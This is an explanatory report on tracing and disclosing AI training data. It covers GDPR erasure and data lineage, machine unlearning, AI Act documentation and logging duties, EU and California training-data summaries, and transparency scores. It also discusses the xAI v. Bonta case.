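The refused applicant learns that the supplier still holds payment records from a contract that ended many years ago. Article 17 of the GDPR gives her a right to erasure if the supplier no longer needs the data or processed them unlawfully, with some exceptions, such as for legal claims. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that credit agencies may not keep information about a discharge from debt for longer than the public insolvency register does.

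The supplier normally has one month to respond to her request. If the request succeeds and covers all 24 of her payments in the source table, the supplier starts at that table and follows the data-set-level links forwards to three tables, two snapshots and four models. These nine objects might contain or depend on her data. The supplier can't use the links to narrow the list further, because they would be the same for any of the 2 million people.

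Record-level lineage shows what happened to her rows in particular:

| Object | Her data | What the supplier does |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned payments | 24 rows | Deletes them |
| Summary table | 1 row | Deletes it |
| Regional default rates | She is one of 40,000 people in a regional figure | Leaves the old figure, and omits her at the next update |
| January snapshot | None: the random sample missed her | Nothing |
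| July snapshot | 1 row, without her customer number | Deletes it |
| Models 1 and 2 | None | Nothing |
| Models 3 and 4 | Both trained on her row | Decides whether to retrain or retire them |

Her data reached six of the nine objects. The supplier didn't need record-level lineage for the cleaned payments and the summary table, because it could have found her rows there by searching for her customer number. It needed lineage for the snapshots because it had removed the number from them. Dates would not have shown which snapshots contained her data, since she was in the source table when the supplier took both and only the random draw determined whether each included her.

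The supplier can instead track data sets everywhere and keep a separate, well-protected list of which customer numbers went into which row of each snapshot. That takes 2.4 million entries instead of 146 million. The list is itself personal data, so it needs an expiry date. The supplier must also decide what to do with her entries in the list after it has erased her rows. The same problem arises for system logs.

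Neither level of lineage covers unrecorded copies. If an analyst exported the summary table to a laptop in May, that copy is a tenth object, and the supplier could tell the applicant in good faith, but wrongly, that it had erased everything. Backups need their own procedure, because restoring one could bring back her erased rows.

Under Article 19 of the GDPR, a supplier that erases a person's data must also tell each recipient of that data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The supplier's Article 30 record lists only categories of recipients, so it also needs a list of the actual companies.

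### Why the trail ends at the weights

Models 3 and 4 are harder to handle than the tables because no single part of them corresponds to the applicant. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. In a common form of training, the computer takes a batch of rows, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the average error, and moves each weight slightly in that direction. Her row contributes to some of these steps. Every later step starts from weights that her row has already changed, so nobody can simply subtract her contribution at the end.

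For simple models, statisticians can estimate the size of her effect. If a model such as a logistic regression has weights θ after training on n rows, removing row i changes them by approximately

(1/n) × H⁻¹ × gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the direction in which row i's error grows fastest, and H describes how sharply the average error curves around θ. With 1.2 million rows, the factor 1/n usually makes the change tiny. The formula shows how far her row moved the weights, but it doesn't determine whether the model still contains personal data about her.

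The EDPB concluded in *Opinion 28/2024* that regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it, or obtaining that data by querying it, is insignificant. A credit model with 40 weights, fitted to 1.2 million people, will often meet this test, but a large language model that can output a private person's address will not.

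According to the same opinion, if a company trained a model on data it held unlawfully, authorities may order it to erase the training data or the model itself. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete models it had developed with its users' photos. A company can carry out such an order only if it knows which models it trained on which data, and data-set-level lineage is enough for this.

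### What unlearning and attribution can add

Machine unlearning means trying to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The most reliable method is to delete the rows and retrain the model. For the credit supplier, the computing might take an hour, but testing, documenting and releasing a new version takes far longer. It therefore makes sense to delete her records from the tables at once and leave them out of the next scheduled retraining.

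*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes a faster method of exact retraining. The developer splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each part and combines their predictions. After an erasure, only the model trained on the erased data needs retraining. On a data set of shopping records, this was 4.63 times faster than retraining everything. The method depends on record-level lineage, because the developer has to know which part contains the person's data. It can also reduce accuracy, since each model learns from fewer examples.

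Retraining a large language model for every erasure request would be too expensive, so developers have tried adjusting the trained model's weights instead. These methods may hide information without removing it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested unlearned models before and after quantisation, a routine step that stores weights with less precision to save memory. Models unlearned with methods designed to preserve general usefulness retained an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% after quantisation to 4 bits. A developer who tested only the full-precision model could therefore report in good faith that the erasure had succeeded, and a customer could then undo it by quantising the model.

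Unlearning is also hard to prove from the outside. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi et al., 2022) showed that training with and without a given record can lead to the same weights. An auditor therefore can't establish from the weights alone that a company has removed someone's data from a model, and needs evidence of the process: the list of deleted rows, the code the company ran and the identifier of the resulting model.

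Training-data attribution traces a model's output back to the examples behind it. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the trillions of words used to train the institute's OLMo language models and, within seconds, finds passages that match an output word for word. A match shows that the passage was in the training data, but doesn't prove that it caused the output, because the model might have learned the same phrase from another text. The search is possible because the institute has the complete training data and publishes them.

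Other methods estimate the causal effect of training data on a model. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) notes that the effect of removing training data is easy to predict for simple models, but that existing estimates for large neural networks often correlated only weakly with the results of retraining. The paper's method came close to the true effect by calculating through the whole training process. A company can use this kind of method only if it has kept the training data and the details of the run, so attribution cannot make up for missing lineage records.

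Attribution would not help the refused applicant much. It might identify the 50 earlier customers whose records lowered her score the most, but their payment histories are private and wouldn't tell her what she could change. It would be more useful to the supplier's engineers, who might discover that those 50 records came from one energy company with faulty data.

### The banks' experience

Large banks have faced a comparable requirement for more than a decade. During the 2008 financial crisis, many could not quickly add up how much they stood to lose if another bank failed. In 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank supervisors, published principles for combining and reporting risk data, known as BCBS 239. Supervisors expect a bank to be able to trace a figure in a risk report back to its source.

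Almost none of the world's most important banks have fully complied with the Basel Committee's principles for risk data aggregation. Supervisors found one that did in a review from March 2017, as A-Team Insight's *BCBS says bank compliance with risk aggregation principles is unsatisfactory* reported, and three in the next assessment. At the end of 2018 there were none, according to the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation*. In the latest published count, from a 2022 assessment of 31 banks, two complied with every principle, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee report on implementing principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023). The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) noted that this was seven years after the expected compliance date.

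The 31 banks' average score hardly changed either, rising by 0.03 between 2019 and 2022 on a scale from 1 (non-compliant) to 4 (fully compliant). The figures come from an analysis by the accounting firm PwC, cited by GARP (2026), an association of risk managers.

These figures measure more than lineage. A bank with excellent lineage could fall short because its board paid too little attention or its reports came too late. The fall from three banks to none may reflect stricter supervisors as much as worse records. The Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), a newsletter based on meetings with supervisors and banks, provides more direct evidence. It gives no new count but describes lineage as still challenging. The reasons include old computer systems, data scattered across many places, links that keep changing, a shortage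 of suitable products and the staff time needed to maintain the records.

Most of these problems come with an organisation's size and age. A young credit supplier with one source table and nine downstream objects could have good lineage within weeks. A phone operator that has merged with three competitors and still runs their billing systems is in much the same position as the banks, and should expect the work to take years. Tracing the data behind its credit decisions first is more realistic than attempting everything at once.

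The newsletter also suggests that banks practise producing unplanned reports before a crisis forces them to. An operator can test erasure in a similar way by inserting an invented applicant's record into its systems, waiting a few months, requesting its deletion and then searching for what remains.

### What audits of public datasets found

The banks controlled most of their own data, but AI developers often train on data sets that third parties assembled from other people's work. Much of the information about where the data came from has been lost before the developers download the data sets. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers and lawyers, has measured how much of this information is missing.

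*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre and colleagues, 2023) audited more than 1,800 text data sets that developers use to refine language models. It traced each one to its creators, sources and original licence, then compared the results with the labels on popular hosting sites. More than 70% of the licences were missing from those sites. More than half of the licences that were listed were wrong, often showing more permissive terms than the creators had set. Developers who relied on the labels could break the terms without knowing it.

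In a second audit, *Consent in Crisis* (2024), the group tracked changes in the permissions that 14,000 web domains set through their instructions to automated crawlers and their terms of service. These domains were sources for three large training collections. Between 2023 and 2024, new crawler instructions closed off about 5% of all the text in C4, one of the collections, and 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service alone restricted 45% of C4.

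Websites introduced most of these restrictions after the data was collected. A website may have allowed a developer to copy a page in 2019 but refused permission in 2024, and without a dated record nobody can establish which terms applied. A website's crawler instructions often conflicted with its terms of service, so a lineage record should keep a copy of both.

The group then extended its work to speech and video. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024) covered almost 4,000 public data sets from 1990 to 2024, with material from 798 sources in 67 countries. Fewer than a third of the data sets had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the underlying content in widely used data sets carried restrictions on commercial use. The original material came with these restrictions, which were lost when someone repackaged it.

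The audits concern copyright licences and website terms more than data protection, and they cover only public data sets, so they can't show how well companies document private collections. But a person's objection or a limit on purpose can be lost in the same way as a licence, when someone copies the data without the conditions. Since the last of these audits, the EU has begun to require providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but a summary written at the end can't restore conditions that nobody recorded at collection. The credit supplier should therefore attach the original purpose, the permission and its date to each data set when it arrives, and have every processing job copy them to its output.

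## Documenting a model and publishing what it was trained on

Lineage records stay inside the company, and outsiders see only the documents that a provider writes from them. For a high-risk system, the main document is the technical documentation, which regulators can demand but the public doesn't see. The provider of a general-purpose AI model keeps a similar file and must also publish a summary of its training data. The phone operator's credit scoring supplier makes a high-risk system, not a general-purpose model, so it must be able to show an authority how it chose and cleaned its payment histories but doesn't have to publish a summary of them.

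### The file for regulators

Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to write the technical documentation before it sells the system, and to keep it up to date. The file has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, in a form that an authority can follow. Annex IV lists the minimum contents. For the credit scoring supplier, they might look like this:

| Part of the file | What the supplier would record |
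|---|---|
| General description | Purpose, version and how it differs from earlier ones, software and hardware it needs, instructions for use |
| Design | How the model turns 40 inputs into a score, what it optimises, the main choices and the reasons for them, any tools from other companies |
| Data | Where the training data came from, and how the supplier selected, labelled and cleaned them |
| Testing | Test data, measures of accuracy and of discriminatory effects, dated and signed test reports |
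| Operation | Expected accuracy, including for particular groups of people; foreseeable harms; how the operator's staff can oversee the system |
| Performance measures | Why the chosen measures suit a credit score |
| Risk management | Risks the supplier identified and what it did about them |
| Changes | Relevant changes over the system's lifetime |
| Standards and declaration | Technical standards the supplier applied, and its signed declaration that the system complies |
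| Monitoring | Plan for checking performance after the sale |

The reasons for design choices are the hardest part of the documentation to write afterwards. The supplier can rerun a test in 2029, but by then everyone may have forgotten why an engineer decided in 2027 to count an unpaid bill as a default after 90 days instead of 60.

Under Article 18, the supplier must keep the file for ten years after it places the system on the market, along with its quality management documents and its declaration of compliance. If the supplier sells a version in January 2028 and the operator still uses it in 2039, the duty to keep the file may have ended before the operator refuses that year's applicants. A supplier that goes on selling the same version would be wise to count from the last sale. Article 18 covers only documents and doesn't require the supplier to keep a working copy of the model, without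 which nobody can recalculate an old score.

Smaller companies and, since the 2026 amendment, small mid-caps may provide the Annex IV information in a simplified way. Under Article 11, the Commission must produce a form for them that assessment bodies must accept. A start-up can write less under each heading, but it must still cover every one and keep the file for ten years.

Providers of general-purpose models must give information to companies that build on their models and to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the phone operator built its customer service chatbot on another company's language model, Article 53 would require the model's provider to give the operator enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet the operator's own duties. This includes the model's intended tasks, its size and architecture, its licence,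 the longest input it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data. The AI Office can also demand the reasoning behind the design, the amount of training data, how the provider looked for biased or unsuitable sources, and the computing power and energy that training used. For the most powerful models, the documentation for the AI Office must also describe safety evaluations and adversarial testing.

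A voluntary code of practice includes a form that shows which items go to the AI Office and which go to downstream companies. Its signatories promise to answer requests from downstream companies, normally within 14 days. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to provide either set of documents unless the model is powerful enough to pose systemic risks, but they must still publish the training data summary.

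### Where the headings came from

Researchers developed much of this as voluntary practice before lawmakers adopted it. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for data sets, modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. A datasheet answers fixed questions about why the data set was created, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, what it is suitable for and who maintains it. Annex IV uses the word "datasheets" in its requirements on training data.

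Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others followed in 2019 with model cards, which summarise a model's intended use, data, performance and limits in a page or two. Their most useful contribution was to report performance separately for different groups, because an overall figure can hide large differences. A credit model might be correct for 90% of applicants overall, but for about 93% of those over 25 and only 72% of younger applicants, who make up a seventh of the total.

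Voluntary use of model cards was patchy. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis of more than 32,000 documentation pages on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Only 44.2% of the models had a card, and the cards often lacked the expected structure and contents.

### The EU's public summary, field by field

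Article 53 requires providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of training content, using an official template. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) states that the summary should help people with legitimate interests exercise their rights. It is mainly intended for copyright holders, but also for people whose personal data went into a model, companies that build on the model, and researchers. The provider must publish the summary by the time it releases the model in the EU, on its own website and wherever else it distributes the model.

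| Field | What the provider publishes | Limit on the detail |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Provider | Name and contact details, and those of an EU representative if the provider is based elsewhere | |
| 1.2 Model | Exact versions, any earlier model it modifies, EU release date | One summary can cover several versions if the contents are identical |
| 1.3 Data overall | Size and kinds of text, images, audio and video; latest collection date; languages | Size in one of three broad bands |
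| 2.1 Public data sets | Name and link for each large data set, general description of the rest | "Large" means over 3% of the public data of that type |
| 2.2 Private data sets | Whether rightsholders licensed data to the provider, and of what type; other private data sets | No names of licensors; other names only if publicly known |
| 2.3 Crawled data | Crawler names, purposes and behaviour; dates; types of site; list of domains | The top 10% of domains by volume; for small and medium-sized firms, the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower |
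| 2.4 User data | Whether the provider trained on prompts or on data from its other services, and which services | General description |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | Models whose output the provider used for training | Names if those models are on the market, otherwise a description |
| 2.6 Other sources | For example, scanned books or labels from paid workers | Narrative description |
| 3.1 Copyright opt-outs | How the provider identified and respected them | Measures only |
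| 3.2 Illegal content | How the provider avoided or removed it | General description |

The Commission limited the detail providers must disclose as a compromise between transparency and trade secrets. It requires the most detail about sources that are already public and the least about licensed data, since licensors know their own contracts. Providers don't have to disclose the proportions in which they mixed their sources.

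Some of the resulting gaps are large. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), a 10,000-fold range. If a provider used 10 trillion tokens from public data sets, it could leave a 250-billion-token set unnamed, because that is only 2.5% of the total. A large provider that crawled 2 million domains would list 200,000, while a small firm would list 1,000. The owner of a small blog would probably not appear on either list. The Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they used a particular domain, but this is voluntary, and the AI Office doesn't check summaries work by work.

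The domain list also leaves out pages the provider got from someone else's crawl. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, copies billions of web pages several times a year and lets anyone download them. The template treats these copies as public data sets, which belong in field 2.1. A newspaper could therefore have thousands of articles in a model's training data and still not appear in field 2.3.

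A provider that continues to train its model must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data change it materially. A company that modifies someone else's model describes only the data it added and links to the original summary. The original summary may not exist yet, because models released before August 2025 don't need one until August 2027. Blankvoort and colleagues found this with SmolLM3-3B, a Hugging Face model whose developers built it from an earlier model that had no summary.

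### Vague and usable entries

A provider can fill in every field and still tell readers almost nothing. The invented entries below show the difference.

| Vague | Usable | What a reader can do with the usable entry |
|---|---|---|
| Public web data, including Common Crawl | Common Crawl, February/March 2024 (CC-MAIN-2024-10), English and German pages only | Search that crawl's index for her own website |
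| Data from our web crawler | ExampleBot, January to June 2025, obeyed robots.txt | Look for ExampleBot in her server's records and block it in future |
| Data from our services | Public posts on our photo app, 2019 to 2024; no private messages | Work out whether her posts are likely to be included, and object |
| We may filter illegal content | Before training, we compared all images with a list of known abuse images and deleted matches | Ask a regulator to check the results |

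A website owner who knows the crawl's date can look up her domain in the public index for that crawl and see which pages Common Crawl copied and when. Any pages missing from the index didn't reach the model through that crawl. If her pages are listed, she has good reason to ask the provider about them, although the provider may have filtered them out before training. Without the date, she would have to search more than 100 crawls going back to 2008, and she could learn little about this model from a match in one of them.

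### California's twelve items

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to generative AI systems that are publicly available to Californians, including free ones. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the twelve items it must cover:

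1. the sources or owners of the data sets;
2. how the data serve the system's purpose;
3. the number of data points, which can be a range or, for changing data sets, an estimate;
4. the types of data points;
5. whether the data include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them;
7. whether they include personal information;
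8. whether they include aggregate consumer information;
9. any cleaning or processing, and its purpose;
10. when the developer collected the data, and whether collection continues;
11. when the developer first used the data;
12. whether the developer used synthetic data.

California requires developers to state whether their training data includes personal information, which the EU template mentions only as an example of what a description might cover. The EU requires the names of crawlers and a list of domains, which California doesn't. The California law covers only systems released since January 2022, while the EU duty has no earliest release date. California has no official template. The law exempts certain security, aviation and defence systems but not small companies, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). It sets no penalties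 of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its unfair competition law.

According to Popular AI, OpenAI's California disclosure describes data across the company's systems under broad headings such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data, and gives around 2018 as the start of collection. An artist cannot tell from it whether any particular system was trained on her drawings.

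### How good the EU summaries are

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades the EU summaries. Its method, which Blankvoort and colleagues developed, divides the template into 242 checks, such as whether the provider gives contact details. An evaluator marks each check as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), and a colleague verifies the marks. The transparency grade combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and the usefulness grade combines accessibility and comprehension.

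The checks have weights from 1 to 25. Contact details have a weight of 5 and the date format has a weight of 1. If these were the only two checks, a summary with contact details and a wrongly formatted date would score 5 out of 6, or 83%, and the reverse would score 17%. The evaluators leave out checks that don't apply, so a provider that never crawled the web loses no points under that heading.

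By early December 2026 the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker listed 80 summaries. The Lab had graded 64 of them:

| Grade | Score | Summaries with this grade for transparency | Summaries with this grade for usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ or A | 90% or more | 6 | 7 |
| B+ or B | 75% to 89% | 9 | 4 |
| C+ or C | 50% to 74% | 46 | 26 |
| D+ or D | 25% to 49% | 3 | 26 |
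| F | Under 25% | 0 | 1 |

Providers were better at completing the form than at giving readers useful information. The best grades went mostly to small or publicly minded developers, including Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative and OpenLLM France. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta received C+ or C for transparency. For usefulness, Google's summaries received a C, and the other three companies' summaries received a D+.

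The grades have limits as evidence. The AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* explains that the evaluators assume an entry is correct unless the summary contradicts itself, so a provider could earn an A+ with a well-written list of invented sources. The researchers chose the scoring weights by their own judgement and hadn't yet tested the method with rightsholders or regulators. They also count optional fields as mandatory, so a provider can lose marks for leaving out something the law doesn't require, and a C doesn't mean that it broke the law. A high grade can partly reflect having less to disclose. Bria AI, for example, could leave much of the template empty because it trained its Bria 3.2 image model only on licensed data.

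The recurring faults don't depend on the weights, because anyone can check them by reading the summaries. In the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a post from August, the researchers found that:

- most providers named well-known collections such as Common Crawl without giving the version;
- no provider listed the domains it had crawled, although the template requires this, and some, including Mistral, didn't name their crawlers;
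- some wrote that they "may use" a filter, which leaves it open whether they did;
- Google covered broad families of models in single documents, even where it had trained the models differently;
- xAI's section on illegal content contained no measures against child sexual abuse material.

Some answers did not address the question. In its data document for the Phi-4 model, the one that received an F, Microsoft answered a question about public data with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information."

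Many summaries were also hard to find. The researchers found some only by accident, and OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act instead of with its model documentation. Blankvoort and colleagues suggest that the AI Office host all summaries on one portal, which would cost little and make it easy to see which are missing.

For now, the Lab has to work that out itself. In early December it listed 46 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, that it believed needed a summary but for which it had found none. The 80 summaries and the 46 models can't be combined into a compliance rate, because one summary can cover several models, and a provider might argue that an existing summary covers a model on the missing list. The list is probably also incomplete, since it has no models from the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot, and none of the 80 summaries are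 from them either.

Companies published more summaries as enforcement approached. In January 2026 the researchers found four summaries and the Phi-4 document, and nothing from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They had found 39 by 7 August, five days after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, and the total doubled in the next four months. MiniMax was the only Chinese provider with a summary in August, but by December ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek had them too. The prospect of fines seems to have persuaded companies to publish something, but most have disclosed little so far.

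### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A broader measure looks at whole companies. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers of foundation models, which are roughly what the AI Act calls general-purpose models. The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators in three areas:

- 34 on the resources behind a model, such as data, labour, computing power and energy;
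- 30 on the model itself, such as its capabilities, risks and testing;
- 36 on its use, such as who uses it and how the company enforces its rules.

The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. But the two years' scores aren't directly comparable. The 2025 index replaced or tightened many indicators, for instance by requiring companies to disclose the five largest sources for each kind of data. It also added four companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14.

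Without these four, the 2025 average is about 49. The same nine companies averaged about 55 the year before, so the like-for-like fall was about 6 points, roughly a third of the headline figure. Even this smaller fall is partly due to stricter questions, though companies also withdrew information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Changes also varied widely between companies. Mistral's score fell by 37 points and Meta's by 29, while IBM's and Writer's rose sharply.

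Companies' willingness to take part also affected the scores. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the researchers contacted in 2024 submitted a report on their own practices, but only 30% did in 2025. The researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13 companies. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so a low score can mean that a company declined to help. The index's website lists the December 2025 edition as current.

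### Why IBM does well on one list and badly on the other

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, yet four of its models are on the Lab's missing list: Granite 4.0 H, 4.1, 4.1 Vision and 4.2. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, the company named its largest public data sets, its crawler, the four organisations that license data to it and the models that generated its synthetic data. It also estimated that 80% of its non-code documents were in English. The EU template wouldn't have required it to name the licensors.

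Much of this information concerns Granite 3.0, which IBM released in 2024 and which doesn't need an EU summary until August 2027. The models listed as missing summaries are newer. IBM may not have written those summaries, or may have put them where the Lab didn't look.

The index credits a company for information it has made public anywhere, on topics researchers chose. Its scoring can be generous: IBM received the point for explaining what it paid for data even though it said a contract barred it from discussing one of the four suppliers. The Lab grades only the legally required summary for a particular model. A company can therefore answer almost all of the index's 100 questions and still be missing four of the required summaries. Writer, another of the index's top three companies, has two models on the list of missing summaries. A business choosing between developers would learn more from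 the index, but a photographer who wants to know what a specific model was trained on needs the summary.

### xAI's case against California

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025. The case, *xAI v. Bonta*, tests two objections that developers raise against disclosing training data: that it exposes trade secrets, and that it forces companies to speak.

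On trade secrets, xAI argued that data sets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. The company claims that compulsory disclosure takes its property without compensation. In its latest court filing, xAI added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. According to Popular AI, California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

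California's reply is convincing for broad entries such as "public web data", which reveal nothing that competitors don't already assume. xAI's argument is stronger for an unusual source, such as an archive that nobody else has thought to license. IBM's openness about its licensors shows that disclosure is possible. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, and according to the index, such companies were much more transparent than others about how they built their models. A developer of consumer products may have less to gain from disclosure.

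The argument about speech depends on how strictly the court examines the law. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and courts apply different tests:

- Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, the state must show a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it. Few laws survive this test.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
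- Under the most lenient test, from the 1985 case *Zauderer*, a state can require factual and uncontroversial information if the burden isn't undue.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help customers choose between products, and applied intermediate scrutiny. He said it "strains credulity" that no consumer could learn anything useful from them. He also rejected the argument that "high-level summary" is too vague, since a precise list follows the phrase. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

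The judge did not declare the law constitutional. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on free speech grounds, because evidence might show that high-level summaries do little for consumers or that the law requires more than is necessary. Both sides face a difficulty here, since a summary too general to reveal a secret may also be too general to help a customer, and xAI would find it hard to argue that a summary detailed enough to help a rival is useless to everyone else.

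The Lab's grades could become evidence here, although they concern the EU's template. xAI could point to the 27 summaries with D+ or lower for usefulness as a sign that such documents don't inform anyone. California could answer that the 11 summaries with B+ or better show that the same form can be informative when a developer fills it in properly. xAI's own EU summary for Grok 4.5 received a C for both transparency and usefulness.

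xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Outside groups filed arguments in July. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports a relaxed test for laws that give the public accurate information about products. A group of AI researchers argued, in a summary from MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), that undisclosed training data can conceal personal information, illegal material and test questions that a model has already seen. At the hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest pressed California on how much information it could demand under a list that the law leaves open-ended.

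The court had not ruled by 28 November, and developers must comply with the law in the meantime. The appeal will decide only whether xAI gets a temporary block on the law, but the court's reasoning could also affect disclosure laws that don't concern training data. xAI wants to confine the *Zauderer* test to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising or to speech that proposes a sale. The Institute for Law & AI warns that this would call into question California's and New York's safety disclosure laws for advanced AI, and perhaps ordinary disclosure rules in fields such as finance.

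## Logging what a system does

The credit supplier and the phone operator need logs to show what the model did with a particular application, because the technical documentation describes only how the supplier built the model. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to produce logs but lets the provider decide nearly everything the logs contain.

### What the Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that a high-risk system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. The duty concerns how the provider designs the system, so an employee who types up each refusal in a spreadsheet doesn't satisfy it. The log must be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

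- **Spotting risks and substantial modifications.** The supplier might log a sudden rise in refusals in one region, or a change to the model file.
- **Monitoring by the provider after the sale.** It might log the share of applications with missing inputs, which can show that the data have drifted away from the training data.
- **Monitoring by the deployer.** It might log each time the service returns no score, so that the operator's staff notice a fault.

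The Act prescribes minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist. These systems must record when each use started and ended, which reference database they checked, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. Someone the police stopped after a false match could in principle find out from the log which image caused it and who confirmed it, but a refused credit applicant has no guarantee that the log holds comparable details.

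Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Each company has to keep only the logs under its control. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers and sends back a score, the supplier holds the log of the calculation, and the operator holds whatever its own software recorded about the refusal.

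Under a special rule for financial institutions, a bank that uses the same credit score keeps the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. The phone operator isn't a bank, so the general rule applies to it. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, notes that the financial rules were not written to identify which part of an AI system caused a decision.

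Mahale also compares the six months with the ten years that a provider must keep the technical documentation. If the operator refuses the woman in May 2028 and both companies keep their logs only for the minimum period, the logs could be gone by December, while the general description of the model stays on file until 2038.

### Whether the log must cover each decision

These articles do not plainly require a log detailed enough to reconstruct a single refusal. Suppose the supplier's system writes one entry an hour, with the model version, the number of applications, the average score, the share of missing inputs and any errors. These entries would partly serve all three purposes, because they would show an outage, a change of model or a drift in the data, but they would contain nothing about the woman.

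Mahale followed the cross-references in Article 12 and found that the provisions behind the three purposes all concern the system as a whole. Article 79, for example, concerns whether a system presents a risk, and Article 72 covers how it performs over its lifetime. Under Article 21, an authority can demand the logs that a provider controls, but the provider has largely decided what is in them. Even Article 73, which requires providers to investigate serious incidents, doesn't specify any record to base the investigation on.

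Article 12 of the AI Act can reasonably be read more strictly. It requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", and a credit scoring system is intended to score individuals. The operator's staff can also hardly notice that the system treats some applicants wrongly unless they can look at individual cases. The GDPR supports the stricter reading too, because the operator must be able to show that it handled each applicant's data properly. A careful supplier will therefore log every decision, but a supplier that logs only hourly totals has an arguable defence until a court, an authority or a technical standard settles the point.

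### The technical standards

Technical standards are supposed to turn such general duties into detailed requirements. If the Commission accepts a European standard and publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. Mahale found that the Commission's specification for logging is 32 words long and tells the standards bodies to cover all the elements of Article 12. It therefore refers back to the Act, which leaves the detail to the standard.

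Standards bodies have been working on ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a European draft that builds on it. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard provides the technical foundations, while the European one connects them to the AI Act and can give rise to the presumption of conformity.

Neither the international standard nor the European one was final in June 2026, when Smith reported that the international standard had reached its last draft stage. *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the German standards body DIN, now lists the international standard with a 2026 number but still lists the German version as a project. The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out to national bodies for comment on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months late. Its publication is scheduled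 for 30 May 2027, six months before the logging duties start for credit scoring, so another delay as long as the last would push it past the start of those duties.

The opening pages of the European draft are public, although Mahale assumed that nobody outside the committees could read the draft, and they mostly support Mahale's reading. They define traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough about how the system was functioning for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The definition doesn't mention the deployer or the affected person. The table of contents has a separate part for remote biometric identification but none for credit scoring.

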